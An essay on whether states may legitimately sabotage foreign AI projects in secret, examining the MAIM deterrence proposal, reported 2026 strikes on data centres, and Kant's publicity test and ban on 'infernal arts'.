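# Covert sabotage of foreign AI projects: can secret coercion be legitimate?

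## What covert sabotage of an AI project is, and what has to be judged

Covert sabotage of a foreign AI project is damage that one state secretly does to another country's AI work to make it fail or slow down. The project may belong to a government or a private company, and the state may damage the training of a model (the long computation that turns data into a working system), the chips and buildings, or the power supply. States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes since at least the Second World War, and some strategists now expect or recommend the same against AI projects that states judge dangerous. The most discussed version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, rival states hold each other back because each can threaten to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

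When a government has carried out such an operation, or wants permission to, the person judging it may be a legislator on an intelligence committee, a ministry lawyer, or a citizen reading about it years later. That person needs to know whether the operation worked, but the harder question is whether a state can have the right to damage another country's project in secret, when the secrecy keeps the people affected from hearing the state's reasons or contesting them.

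### The terms

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or degrading a project so that it fails or slows, whereas espionage takes information and leaves the project running. A spy who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may do its owner great harm, but the owner still has the model. Espionage often comes first, since a saboteur has to know what to hit, and the same access can serve both. The two still need to be judged separately, because a state that has lost secrets can carry on with its plans, while sabotage overrides a decision that was the state's to make.

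An operation is covert when its sponsor means to stay hidden, or at least to be able to deny involvement. The classic definition comes from the US National Security Council, which in 1948 described covert operations as activities planned so that American responsibility would not be evident to unauthorised persons, and so that the government could plausibly disclaim them if they came to light. Its examples included sabotage but not espionage. The philosopher Andrew Alexandra, discussing this definition in a chapter of Henschke, Miller and colleagues' *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions* (2024), points out that the act itself can be in plain view. A data centre fire that everyone can see is a covert operation if the state that set it can deny having done so. In a clandestine operation, the act itself is hidden. Sabotage of a training run could easily be both covert and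 clandestine, with the engineers blaming their own mistakes for a disappointing model. In an overt operation, the state acts openly and acknowledges what it did.

Whether an operation is covert also depends on the audience. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned in England in 2018, the British government and its allies were sure enough of Russian responsibility to impose sanctions. Alexandra cites a poll from that October in which 28 per cent of Russians blamed British intelligence and 3 per cent blamed Russian intelligence. In the Korean War, the American and Soviet governments both hid from their publics that their pilots were fighting each other, apparently to avoid pressure to escalate, though the commanders on both sides knew. Similarly, a government whose AI project was sabotaged might work out within weeks who was responsible, while the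 saboteur's own voters might never learn of it.

Most sabotage of AI projects would also be preventive coercion, which means using force or damage to stop a feared danger that is not yet imminent. A state that ruins a training run is acting on a forecast of what a model that does not yet exist could do, and the government that would control the model might not use it that way, whereas a state that destroys a missile as its crew prepares to launch it is defending itself against an attack. Alexandra gives the standard reason for barring force based on such forecasts: if states could strike whenever they feared a rival's future strength, each would have a reason to go to war as soon as it calculated that war was to its advantage.

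He makes an exception for computer networks, because nobody can fully secure them. On his account, a state may covertly enter a rival's networks so that it can hit back later, and may perhaps use a cyber weapon in a targeted way to prove that it can. But it may attack those networks only if the rival attacks first, so the exception does little to justify crippling a project whose owner has attacked nobody. The allowance for demonstrations doesn't help much either, because damage that passes for an engineering failure doesn't show anyone what the state can do.

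Legitimacy is the right to decide and act on a matter, and an act can turn out well without it. A neighbour who breaks into a house at night and disconnects a faulty boiler may save a family, but he had no right to be there. An act can also be legitimate and mistaken, as when an inspector with a warrant condemns a sound boiler. Arguments about covert action often confuse legitimacy with good results. Defenders of the American operations against Salvador Allende's government in Chile, which ended in the coup of 1973, have said that the operations made a communist takeover of much of South America less likely. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the United States was entitled to work in secret against a government that Chileans had elected. Some people will reply that a large enough danger creates the entitlement by itself. They may be right, but they have to argue for that as well as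 show that the danger was large.

### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers what happens if one state gets close to building superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that the state could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly", an advantage big enough to upend the nuclear balance and leave its rivals subject to its will. Both outcomes harm rivals, so they have a reason to act without knowing which one they face.

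Rivals also have a reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. They imagine a system that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a rival that waited for proof might get it too late to act. As precedents for this kind of fear, they cite Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, and the United States has lived with both arsenals for decades, so these precedents can also support the case against acting early, though it is hard to say how much of that outcome was luck.

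The remaining step in the argument is that sabotage is easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push total spending to several hundreds of billions, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A state should therefore expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. Hendrycks and colleagues say the AI powers are already in this position, and they recommend maintaining it by improving states' capacity for cyberattacks on AI projects and making the steps of escalation clear to all sides. Their escalation ladder has five rungs, the second of which they compare to Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment. The two right-hand columns below add what the target would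 probably know at each rung.

| Rung | What the attacking state does | Would the target notice? | Would it know who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about a rival's AI projects | Not if it works | Not if it works |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrades training or hardware | Perhaps only as poor results | Not provably |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centres or power plants by cyber means | Yes | Possibly not |
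| Attack on data centres | Uses physical force on the buildings or their power supply | Yes | Usually |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens assets unrelated to AI | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of model weights on the ladder's covert sabotage rung, but theft alone leaves the project intact and belongs with espionage. By an "overt" cyberattack they mean one with visible effects. If the sponsor denies responsibility, the attack is still a covert operation, so the problem of secrecy also arises above the rung labelled covert sabotage.

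The lines between the rungs also distinguish kinds of attack, but they do not set a danger threshold, meaning the stated point at which an AI project counts as dangerous enough to be stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell destabilising projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, and they think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that would help. Until such inspections exist, a rival would act on its own belief that a project is dangerous, and that belief may rest on intelligence that nobody outside its government has checked.

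MAIM might prevent sabotage as well as cause it, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. Covert interference with a computation also kills fewer people than a missile does. But the argument for MAIM is mostly a prediction that frightened states will attack each other's projects, and that prediction does not give them the right to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a merit that some cyberattacks leave few signs of intrusion and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". This is troubling for legitimacy, because diplomatic fallout is one of the few consequences a state faces for a wrongful attack. It is also doubtful whether a government can declare such a policy and deny each use of it.

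The following May, Barnett and Scher (2025) treated much the same situation as one of four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, with much less confidence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development, so they support a plan that competes with MAIM. In their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, countries keep AI capabilities low by threatening to interfere with each other's development. Some sabotage may take place, or the threat alone may be enough.

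Their doubts are mostly practical. Deterrence needs red lines that everyone knows about and rivals can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the threat, and a target that weighs the costs as expected. States would have to detect a forbidden project and respond within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. That looks feasible while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but much less so if a small amount of further training on an existing model is enough to pass the permitted level. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Sabotage might also become less effective over time, because victims learn from each attack what to fix.

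Barnett and Scher rate the scenario's risk of war as high, of losing control of AI as medium, and of misuse as low. They rate all three risks as low for the halt they prefer. These are judgements, and others could rate the scenarios differently. The high rating for war still matters, because people usually defend covert sabotage as the alternative to war.

### Actual cases

Barnett and Scher's historical examples of sabotage all concern the nuclear programmes of Germany (during the Second World War), Iran and North Korea. A search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a state covertly sabotaging an AI project. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, and a laboratory might mistake successful sabotage for ordinary bad results. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this unpredictability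 gives an attacker cover.

Open attacks on data centres, by contrast, happened in 2026, during the war that began with the American and Israeli offensive against Iran. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that scale. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work, and Amazon declined to comment on that. Several banks and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability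 to physical disasters* (2026).

In July the Guards said they had hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, though TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) has only their word for it. Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). These were general cloud facilities, and Iran publicly took responsibility.

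The closest thing to an attack on an AI project was a strike on 5 April 2026 that hit the data centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) relays Iranian media reports that the site supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* reports that the platform opened in early 2025 to bring Iran's domestic AI projects together, and that Iran's first vice president publicly condemned Donald Trump for the bombing. Both accounts draw on Iranian sources, and neither gives an American or Israeli reason for choosing the target, so it is unclear whether the strike was aimed at the AI platform. Iran could name its attacker and protest the next day, whereas the target of covert sabotage must first find out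 who was responsible.

Other accusations between states concern acts other than sabotage. In September 2026 three US agencies accused four Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation", the extraction of a rival model's capabilities from its answers. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports Beijing's denial. In December IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reported on a New York Times investigation into foreign spies at American AI companies. In both cases, the foreign party is allegedly taking something from a rival. Roth (2026), in *Whose AI?*, discusses a report that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media have been amplifying American opposition to new data centres, and he fears that officials will use the report to dismiss genuine local objections. Such propaganda may slow construction, but it leaves the decision with local residents.

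The closest allegation of prepared state sabotage concerns China's National Time Service Center, not an AI project. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the foreign ministry's charge that the US National Security Agency had positioned itself to disrupt the center. The ministry says Washington has never responded.

### The judgements, in order

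An operation against an AI project raises several questions, and their order matters because a finding that the danger was great tends to keep people from considering the others. The first questions are whether the act was sabotage, from whom its sponsor hid it, and which danger threshold the sponsor relied on. The next is whether it passes Kant's publicity test, under which an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the agent cannot make its maxim, the rule it acts on, public. If only the single operation has to stay hidden, the question becomes whether the state could openly adopt its rules for when and how to act secretly, which is known as second-order publicity. The next step is to identify who is owed a justification, because accountability means that others can hold an agent to a standard, learn what it did and penalize it if it fell short. After that come the operational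 reasons for secrecy and how long they last, since a state can also choose deferred disclosure and publish the operation and its reasons after a fixed time or event. Then there is the question of whether secret oversight, meaning review by cleared legislators, judges or inspectors who may not tell the public what they learn, can replace public review at home, and what the state must disclose to other states. The claim that an operation was necessary even though it fails these tests comes last.

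## Applying Kant's publicity test to a sabotage plan

Immanuel Kant set out his publicity test in 1795, in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, an essay in the form of a treaty between states. He wanted a quick way to recognise an unjust political claim without first settling every fact about the states and people involved. Whatever those facts are, he argued, anyone who claims a right must be able to claim it in public, because justice has to be something people can know about. He concluded that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust "if their maxim is not consistent with publicity".

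Kant then describes the sort of maxim he has in mind. Its owner cannot disclose it without defeating his own purpose, so he has to keep it secret, and if he admitted to it he would meet resistance from everyone. Kant thought one could predict this resistance without asking anybody, and that it could have only one source, the injustice with which the maxim threatens them all. For someone with a sabotage plan to judge, the reasoning comes to four steps:

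1. State the maxim, including what triggers the action, what the state will do and what it hopes to achieve.
2. Imagine announcing it to everyone it affects, including the rival government, other states and the public at home.
3. Ask whether the announcement would defeat the purpose.
4. If it would, ask whether the resistance that defeats it is due to injustice in the maxim.

Kant treats the last two steps as one, because he takes universal resistance as proof of injustice. Separating them helps, because much of the criticism of the test concerns whether the last step follows from the one before it.

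A secret operation can pass Kant's publicity test if the state could announce the maxim, or rule, behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), only the maxim has to be fit for disclosure, not the act itself or the agent's real motives, and the audience is an ideal, rational public. A minister could therefore apply the test in private, without announcing anything, and could not reject or approve a plan merely because of how voters would react. The result may change with how generally the state words the maxim.

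Although failing the test counts against a maxim, passing it does not prove the maxim just. Iran's Revolutionary Guards publicly claimed their strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026, but their ability to do so is no evidence that the strikes were just. Kant adds an affirmative formula for maxims that need publicity to succeed, but he hardly develops it.

### Attacking a neighbour because it has grown strong

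Kant applies the formula to three disputes between states. The one closest to AI sabotage concerns a neighbour whose acquisitions have given it formidable power (*potentia tremenda*). The states around it are afraid, though it has not harmed them. Kant asks whether they may assume that "because it can oppress" it will, and whether the weaker ones may therefore join forces and attack first.

Kant asks what would happen if the allied states announced this policy. Their neighbour would strike before they were ready, and their alliance would be little use against a power that knew how to divide its enemies. Announcing the maxim would bring on the evil they feared sooner. Because they can act on it only if they hide it, Kant concludes that it is unjust.

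Suppose a government believes that a rival is about to train a model that would give the rival a decisive military advantage. The government has gained access to the training system and plans to corrupt the run. An honest statement of its maxim would be "When a rival's AI project could give it the power to dominate us, we will secretly disable the project, without waiting for the rival to harm us, and deny that we did." Describing the maxim as protecting its citizens, as the government might prefer, would leave out what it intends to do and would fit an invasion equally well.

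If the government announced that it planned to sabotage a rival's AI project and lie about it, the rival would look for the intruder, move the work somewhere harder to reach, and probably speed it up. Nobody would believe the government's later denials, and rivals would blame it for training runs that had failed for ordinary reasons.

Kant's claim that an unjust maxim threatens everyone fits this case well, because others besides the rival would object. The maxim applies to projects based on what they could do, and the saboteur alone decides which ones qualify. Every state with a serious AI project therefore has a reason to resist, even if it only wants to sell software. So do the saboteur's own citizens, since a rival acting on the same maxim would attack laboratories in their country.

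The comparison with *potentia tremenda* is imperfect because Kant was thinking of territory. A data centre built on a state's own land takes nothing from its neighbours and can serve hospitals or a weapons programme, so it is weaker evidence of danger than the open seizure of provinces. But waiting may be more dangerous with AI. Weaker states can often form an alliance after a neighbour has conquered a province, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect an AI lead to grow so quickly that rivals who wait may never catch up. If they are right, the stakes are higher than Kant imagined, but a state still could not announce the covert maxim and then carry it out.

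Kant's other two examples also have counterparts in AI policy. In one, a state has promised another state aid or territory, but its own survival now seems to require breaking the promise. Its ruler might reason that he made the promise as a sovereign, who answers to nobody, and can release himself from it as the state's highest official, who must answer to the state. Kant replies that no one would ally with a ruler who admitted to thinking this way. Likewise, no one would sign a pact against attacking AI facilities with a government that admitted to privately reserving the right to attack them in an emergency.

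In Kant's remaining example, a large state wants to absorb a small one that divides its territory. The large state cannot announce this plan, because small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the same territory. Kant adds that an injustice can be very great even when its object is small. The small scale of the damage is therefore a weak defense for a saboteur who has ruined one training run.

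The publicly declared part of MAIM is a harder case, because a threat cannot deter a government that has not heard it. Suppose a state announces that it will disable any project that passes a stated danger threshold. The announcement works if rivals hold back, but it defeats itself, as in Kant's example, if they race to pass the threshold before anyone can stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to hold back, while Kant expected the stronger power to move first.

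| Maxim | Likely effect of announcing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly disable any rival project that could give its owner dominance, and deny it | Rivals hide, protect or speed up their projects, and nobody believes the denials | Fails |
| Promise to leave rivals' projects alone, but break the promise if survival seems to require it | No state relies on the promise | Fails |
| Publicly threaten to disable any project past a stated threshold | Rivals hold back, or race to pass the threshold first | Depends on which they do |
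| Openly disable any rival project at will, because nobody can prevent it | None, since rivals cannot resist | Not self-defeating, but this does not make it just |

The third result depends on a forecast, which is awkward for Kant because he thought reason alone was enough to apply the test. *How transcendental are Kant's principles of public law?* (2016) addresses this difficulty by examining which public Kant meant and whether his principles can select maxims without help from experience. It ends with a moderate interpretation, in which they are higher-order principles for making and enforcing law. This is a more modest role than Kant claimed, but the principles would still help a legislator decide what powers to give an intelligence agency.

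### Where Kant seems to permit the attack

Two years later Kant appeared to take the opposite view. In §56 of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he lists grounds on which a state may go to war in the state of nature, where no common authority stands above states. One is that another state has begun preparing for war. Another is a "menacing increase in another state's power", which he again calls *potentia tremenda*. Such power wrongs the weaker state, he writes, "before any deed on its part", so the weaker state may legitimately strike first while the state of nature lasts. A government could quote this passage to defend disabling a rival's AI project merely because the project would make the rival strong.

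Orend (1999), in *Kant's Just War Theory*, attributes the change to the more sombre outlook of the later work. *Perpetual Peace* describes the world that states should aim for, while the legal part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* treats that world as very distant and gives ground rules for the long transition. In the meantime no court can protect a state's rights, so the state may have to protect them itself. Kant permits force that is a "hindrance to a hindrance of freedom", meaning force against someone who is wrongly restricting the freedom of others. Orend argues that a threat can restrict freedom as much as an attack does. A state that gives way because it expects an invasion has lost its freedom to decide the matter, even though no soldier has crossed the border.

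Orend also attaches conditions to this right to attack first. He reads Kant as requiring a credible and imminent threat of invasion or attack. On his reading, the state must first make a serious attempt at a peaceful solution, and the people must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war. The state must also publicly proclaim its resort to force to the enemy, so that deceit does not mar the process. If he is right, covert sabotage of a half-built AI system would be hard to square with the requirement of an imminent threat, and it plainly violates the requirement of a proclamation.

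The demand for imminence is the weakest part of this reading. Orend adds it himself, as what Kant "presumably" meant by threats, whereas Kant writes that the stronger state does wrong by its mere condition. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'*, accepts more of what Kant wrote and argues that he was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than readers usually suppose. She quotes §42 of the same work, where Kant says that nobody has to wait for actual hostility before coercing someone who threatens him by his very nature. In her view, Kant's limits on war depend on whether the two sides could trust each other afterwards, not directly on proportionality. A state might then have a right to stop a frightening project but no right to use certain means.

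Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez (2025), in *Kant's Spies*, are more troubled by how a state would apply the right. They accept that it follows from self-defence, but ask when a state's military growth begins to wrong others, whether perceived risk is enough to justify an attack, and how a state would know that the time had come. These questions are even harder for AI because a state cannot measure an unfinished model's abilities the way it can count tanks.

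### The sixth article and the "infernal arts"

Shell's point about trust comes from the sixth preliminary article of *Perpetual Peace*, where Kant forbids states at war to commit acts that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace. He names the use of assassins and poisoners, breach of surrender, and incitement to treason within the enemy state, and ends the list with "and so forth". He calls such methods "infernal arts" and a few lines later counts the use of spies among them.

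Kant sees war in the state of nature as a regrettable way of asserting a right when there is no court to go to. If the two sides lose all trust in each other, they cannot make peace, and the war becomes one of extermination, which would bring perpetual peace "only in the vast graveyard of the human race". He also predicts that states which use infernal arts in war will not give them up when it ends. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he repeats the ban and extends it to spreading false reports. He also argues there that a state which uses its subjects for such work makes them unfit to be citizens, and so makes itself unfit to deal with other states as an equal.

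Toni Erskine traces Kant's firm rejection of espionage mainly to his ethics. Spies deceive, nobody could make deception a universal rule without destroying the trust it relies on, and a deceived person cannot consent to what the deceiver is doing. Erskine treats trust between states as secondary, but Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez think it is central. Kant wanted states to leave the state of nature and settle their disputes by law, which they cannot do if each expects the others to spy whenever it seems necessary. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez also connect the sixth article with the publicity test, because infernal arts must stay secret to work, though they note that Kant never applied the test to espionage himself.

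Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue that Kant went too far in ruling out spying. A state cannot defend itself against an attack unless it can find out that one is coming, so his own account of self-defence ought to allow some spying. They also defend some kinds of deception. During the Second World War the Allies used a double agent to mislead Germany about its long-range rockets, and the Germans shortened the range, which spared part of London. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez believe that even Kant could have accepted this, because the lie only deprived the Germans of information they needed for an unjust end.

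Their other criticism is that spying can build trust. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's means of monitoring compliance. In 1955 George Blake, a British intelligence officer working for the Soviets, revealed that the British were about to tap telephone lines in Berlin. Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue that the taps reassured both sides that no attack was imminent, because the Soviets knew about them. They conclude that states may provisionally tolerate some espionage, as Kant tolerated certain unjust domestic arrangements so long as they still allowed a transition to a condition governed by law.

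Kant did not mention sabotage, but there are good grounds to infer that his sixth article covers it. An agency that persuades an engineer to damage his own government's AI system is inciting treason, which Kant names. An agency that disguises the damage as an engineering error is spreading false information. Kant feared that such habits would outlast a war, and sabotage of AI projects would introduce them between states that are at peace.

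Someone could object that all of Kant's examples are more serious than a spoiled computation, and that an undiscovered operation cannot destroy trust. The first objection has some force, particularly when the sabotage kills no one and the agency recruits no traitors. The second is much weaker, because a state cannot be sure its operation will stay hidden, and governments that merely suspect each other of sabotage already have reason to distrust each other's assurances.

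Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez's case for espionage does not carry over to sabotage either. They separate spying from the other infernal arts because it can produce reliable information, which may calm a frightened government or make a treaty possible. Damaging a rival's project produces no such information. To show how assassination harms the prospects for peace, they cite William Tobey's warning that killing nuclear scientists in Iran's programme might make a negotiated solution less likely by increasing hostility and mistrust among the people working in it. Sabotage of an AI laboratory could have a similar but milder effect. Any treaty limiting AI would probably need inspections, and a government deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors would consult engineers who believed that foreigners had corrupted their work.

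A saboteur could still claim that the delay gave diplomats time to reach an agreement. This is possible, but the time gained would have to be worth more than the trust lost, and the saboteur's government might not learn how much trust it had lost until the negotiations failed.

### Whether the test only measures power

Kant admits that a state with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal its plans. His example of rebellion, the only domestic case he works through, shows how much power affects the test. He argues that a people founding a state could not announce a rule that it will revolt if its ruler becomes a tyrant, because a ruler subject to that condition would not really be the ruler. But the ruler can announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, since Kant assumes that his power is irresistible. Kant concludes that rebellion is wrong, although he grants that the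 tyrant suffers no injustice when his people depose him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the stronger a despot is, the more maxims he can announce without frustrating them. Likewise, a large state that knows nobody will defend its small neighbour can declare that it means to annex it. A state with an overwhelming lead in cyberattack could announce that it would cripple every foreign AI project, while a weaker state trying to stop that state's own project would have to work in secret, so only the weaker state's maxim would defeat itself if announced.

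Passing the test does not show that a plan is just, so the stronger state gains no approval by passing. The weaker state has the better complaint, since its plan fails the test only because the state lacks power. Part of the trouble is that in his general statement of the test Kant seems to ask whether a rational public could accept the maxim, while in his examples he asks whether opponents could frustrate it.

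A judge can correct for power in the fourth step by asking whether the people affected would have good reason to object even if they could do nothing about it. The stronger state then fails the test, because nobody has good reason to let one government cripple everyone else's research as it pleases. The weaker state may do better, provided its maxim covers only projects that really are attempts to dominate others. Kant presented his test as easy to apply, but with this correction it no longer is, because the judge has to decide which objections are good.

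### When secrecy is needed but nothing is wrong

Police often need secrecy for reasons unrelated to injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state planning an operation against a local mafia. If the state announced the date, the mafiosi would hide and the operation would be useless, but this is no reason to think it unjust. Novak (2025) describes international negotiation, the main alternative to sabotage, as "notoriously incompatible with publicity". If the test condemned every plan that publicity would spoil, it would rule out negotiation too.

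The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that secrecy can sometimes make an act right, even one that it would be wrong to recommend in public. He thought an occasional lie may do good, but if everyone openly accepted such lies, people would lose their aversion to lying and the practice would spread. A saboteur might similarly reason that a rare, well-aimed operation could prevent a catastrophe, but that announcing the practice would lead other states to copy it.

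Sidgwick himself identified the weakness in this reasoning. In a community of clear-thinking utilitarians, nobody could make an exception for himself while holding that others in his position should not do the same, because he would have no reason to expect them to act differently. Few governments are able to sabotage an advanced AI project, and their intelligence agencies have similar fears and tools, so each should expect the others to reach the same conclusion. An operation that is acceptable only if it stays rare is therefore unlikely to remain acceptable when several rivals have the same reasons to carry one out.

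The police raid is still a problem for the test, and in 1996 the philosopher David Luban proposed a fix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if whatever would frustrate the maxim rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafiosi hide to escape the law, which is not a justifiable ground, so their hiding does not count against the raid.

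Applying the test to sabotage means asking who would resist and why. An engineer who closes a security hole is protecting work he is entitled to protect. A government that refuses to let a foreign agency set its research policy is defending its right to make that decision, and other countries with AI projects have good reason to fear that they will be next. A ruler who wants AI in order to subjugate his neighbours has no such justification. But Luban requires only that the grounds for resistance be justifiable in part, and in an ordinary case several of those who would resist have perfectly good reasons. The covert maxim therefore fails even after the repair.

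A narrower maxim would do better. Suppose states have agreed by treaty not to train models above a certain level, and one of them is secretly doing so. If the others acted on the rule "disable projects that their owners have promised not to build", the offender would be resisting to protect its own breach, and the countries that had kept their promise would have little to fear. This is probably the best case for covert sabotage under Kant's test, but a treaty is not enough. Police can defend a raid because a legislature has defined the crime and a court can examine the evidence afterwards. If the saboteur alone decides that a state has broken the treaty, other states cannot tell enforcement from an attack on a competitor.

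### Rivals without a common law

A saboteur could also deny that the test applies. Kant says that we can speak of international law only if some law-governed condition already exists between states, and he uses the test assuming that they have made a compact to preserve peace. He had in mind a voluntary league that promotes peace, as Kleingeld describes it in *Kant's theory of peace*, rather than a world government. Rival AI powers have no such league with authority over AI. On this argument they are still in the state of nature, where §56 permits an attack on a state that has grown too strong. The argument would also remove the apparent contradiction between Kant's two texts, since each would apply to a different condition.

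Orend asks whether the founding of the United Nations and the growth of human rights have taken the right to make war away from individual states. He suspects Kant would say no, because states still have no reliable assurance that others will respect their rights. If so, a government could reasonably claim that §56 describes its situation.

Even if the publicity test does not apply where states share no common law, Kant's ban on methods that destroy trust still does. He wrote that ban, the sixth preliminary article of *Perpetual Peace*, for states at war, where the absence of a common law is most complete. He also ridicules politicians who treat the mere probability of another state's superior power as legal grounds for destroying peaceful states. Covert sabotage of a project whose owner has threatened nobody is close to what he ridicules, though a defender could answer that a project aimed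 at domination is not peaceful.

Philosophers also disagree about how to act when others act badly. Christine Korsgaard has argued that it is sometimes permissible to sidestep the moral law in the face of evil. Zinkin (2016) replies that publicity is the way to deal with evil in a world that falls short of the ideal, and that moral progress becomes possible when people are open about their maxims. She is writing about moral philosophy in general, but applied to states, her view would favour publishing the evidence about a dangerous project and saying openly what the state will do if the project continues. This would warn the rival, which is a serious drawback if the danger is close, but it would also let other governments judge whether the fear was justified.

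In the passage from §42 that Shell quotes, Kant says of states in a lawless condition that those who choose to remain in it do each other no injustice when they fight, because whatever holds for one holds equally for the other. But they do injustice "to the highest degree" in wanting to remain in it. A government that defends its sabotage by pointing to the absence of common rules should therefore be trying to create some, for example by offering to accept the same limits and inspections on its own projects that it wants on its rival's. Until such rules exist, it also has no grounds to complain of injustice when a foreign agency sabotages its laboratories.

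## Deciding what must be public: the policy or the operation

A government that offers to accept common limits has to say what rule it follows now, and officials can word the rule behind a single plan in very different ways. Suppose an intelligence agency has secret access to a rival's computing cluster, the linked chips on which the rival trains its models, and wants permission to ruin a training run. Its officials could state their maxim in any of these forms:

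- "Disable this cluster on this night."
- "Secretly disable any project that passes a stated danger threshold, within stated limits and subject to review."
- "Do whatever protects us."

A government can honestly describe the plan as a general policy or as a specific operation, but the publicity test gives different results for the two descriptions. If the government is free to choose the wording, it therefore has some control over the result.

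### Wordings that are too narrow or too wide

The maxim "Disable this cluster on this night" fails the publicity test because, if the agency announced it, the rival would take the machines offline before evening. The police raid on the mafia also fails once the police name the date, and a ministry that published the location of its weapons stores would be helping thieves, yet neither does anything unjust by keeping quiet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which follows Luban here, the more narrowly someone words a maxim, the more likely publicity is to frustrate it. At this level of detail, nearly every operation that relies on surprise fails the test, including the just ones, so the failure is no evidence against this plan in particular.

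"Do whatever protects us" has the opposite problem. A government can announce it without changing any rival's plans, because every rival already assumed as much. But it would also permit poisoning the chief engineer or invading the country. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. An ideal public might find it plausible that any means will do if it serves the utilitarian ideal. Since that maxim doesn't mention secrecy, it would pass the test, and its followers could then hide everything they did. People abroad would have every reason to reject a rule that puts no limit on what may be done to them, but they couldn't frustrate it by rejecting it.

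Freedom of information laws show what a general rule needs in order to permit some secrecy but not all. Under these laws citizens can ask for government documents, and an authority that refuses normally has to give its grounds, but the grounds can reveal the secret. If a newspaper asks for the file on the sabotage of a named foreign laboratory, and the agency replies that it is withholding the file for state security, the newspaper learns that the file exists. American law therefore allows a Glomar response, in which the agency refuses to confirm or deny that the document exists.

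The encyclopedia concludes that a rule permitting such responses can pass Kant's test. Roughly, the rule is that an authority may withhold its reasons, or even the document's existence, when it has a legitimate ground for refusing access and an explanation would defeat that ground. The rule is general, but it has two conditions: the list of legitimate grounds is open to public debate, and there are procedural checks on how officials use it. Without those conditions it would amount to "we tell you what suits us", which a government could announce just as easily. The rule is therefore acceptable because of its conditions, not because it is easy to announce, and "Do whatever protects us" has no such conditions.

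A broadly worded maxim can also hide a deception that a narrower one would expose. The encyclopedia imagines courts whose true purpose is to keep the peace, but whose rulings people accept more readily if they think the purpose is justice. If the courts announced the maxim "let people believe that we aim at justice", it would defeat itself. They could announce "when people's mistaken belief about which legitimate goal we pursue serves that goal, leave them to it" without that problem, although the deception is the same. A saboteur could likewise replace "let the rival's engineers blame their own mistakes" with "permit false beliefs where they serve a legitimate end", which would also cover lying to the saboteur's own parliament.

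### Finding the rule officials actually follow

The right level of generality is an unsolved problem, which Pozen (2010) calls the problem of specification in *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article about the structure of government secrets. At a high enough level, he points out, hardly any secret is so "deep" that outsiders have no idea it exists. If everyone knows that the president is trying to defeat terrorists, nobody can claim to be completely surprised by the means he uses, though people do find some means more shocking than others. Pozen has no general answer, but thinks it helps to ask what notice people had and what they could reasonably expect.

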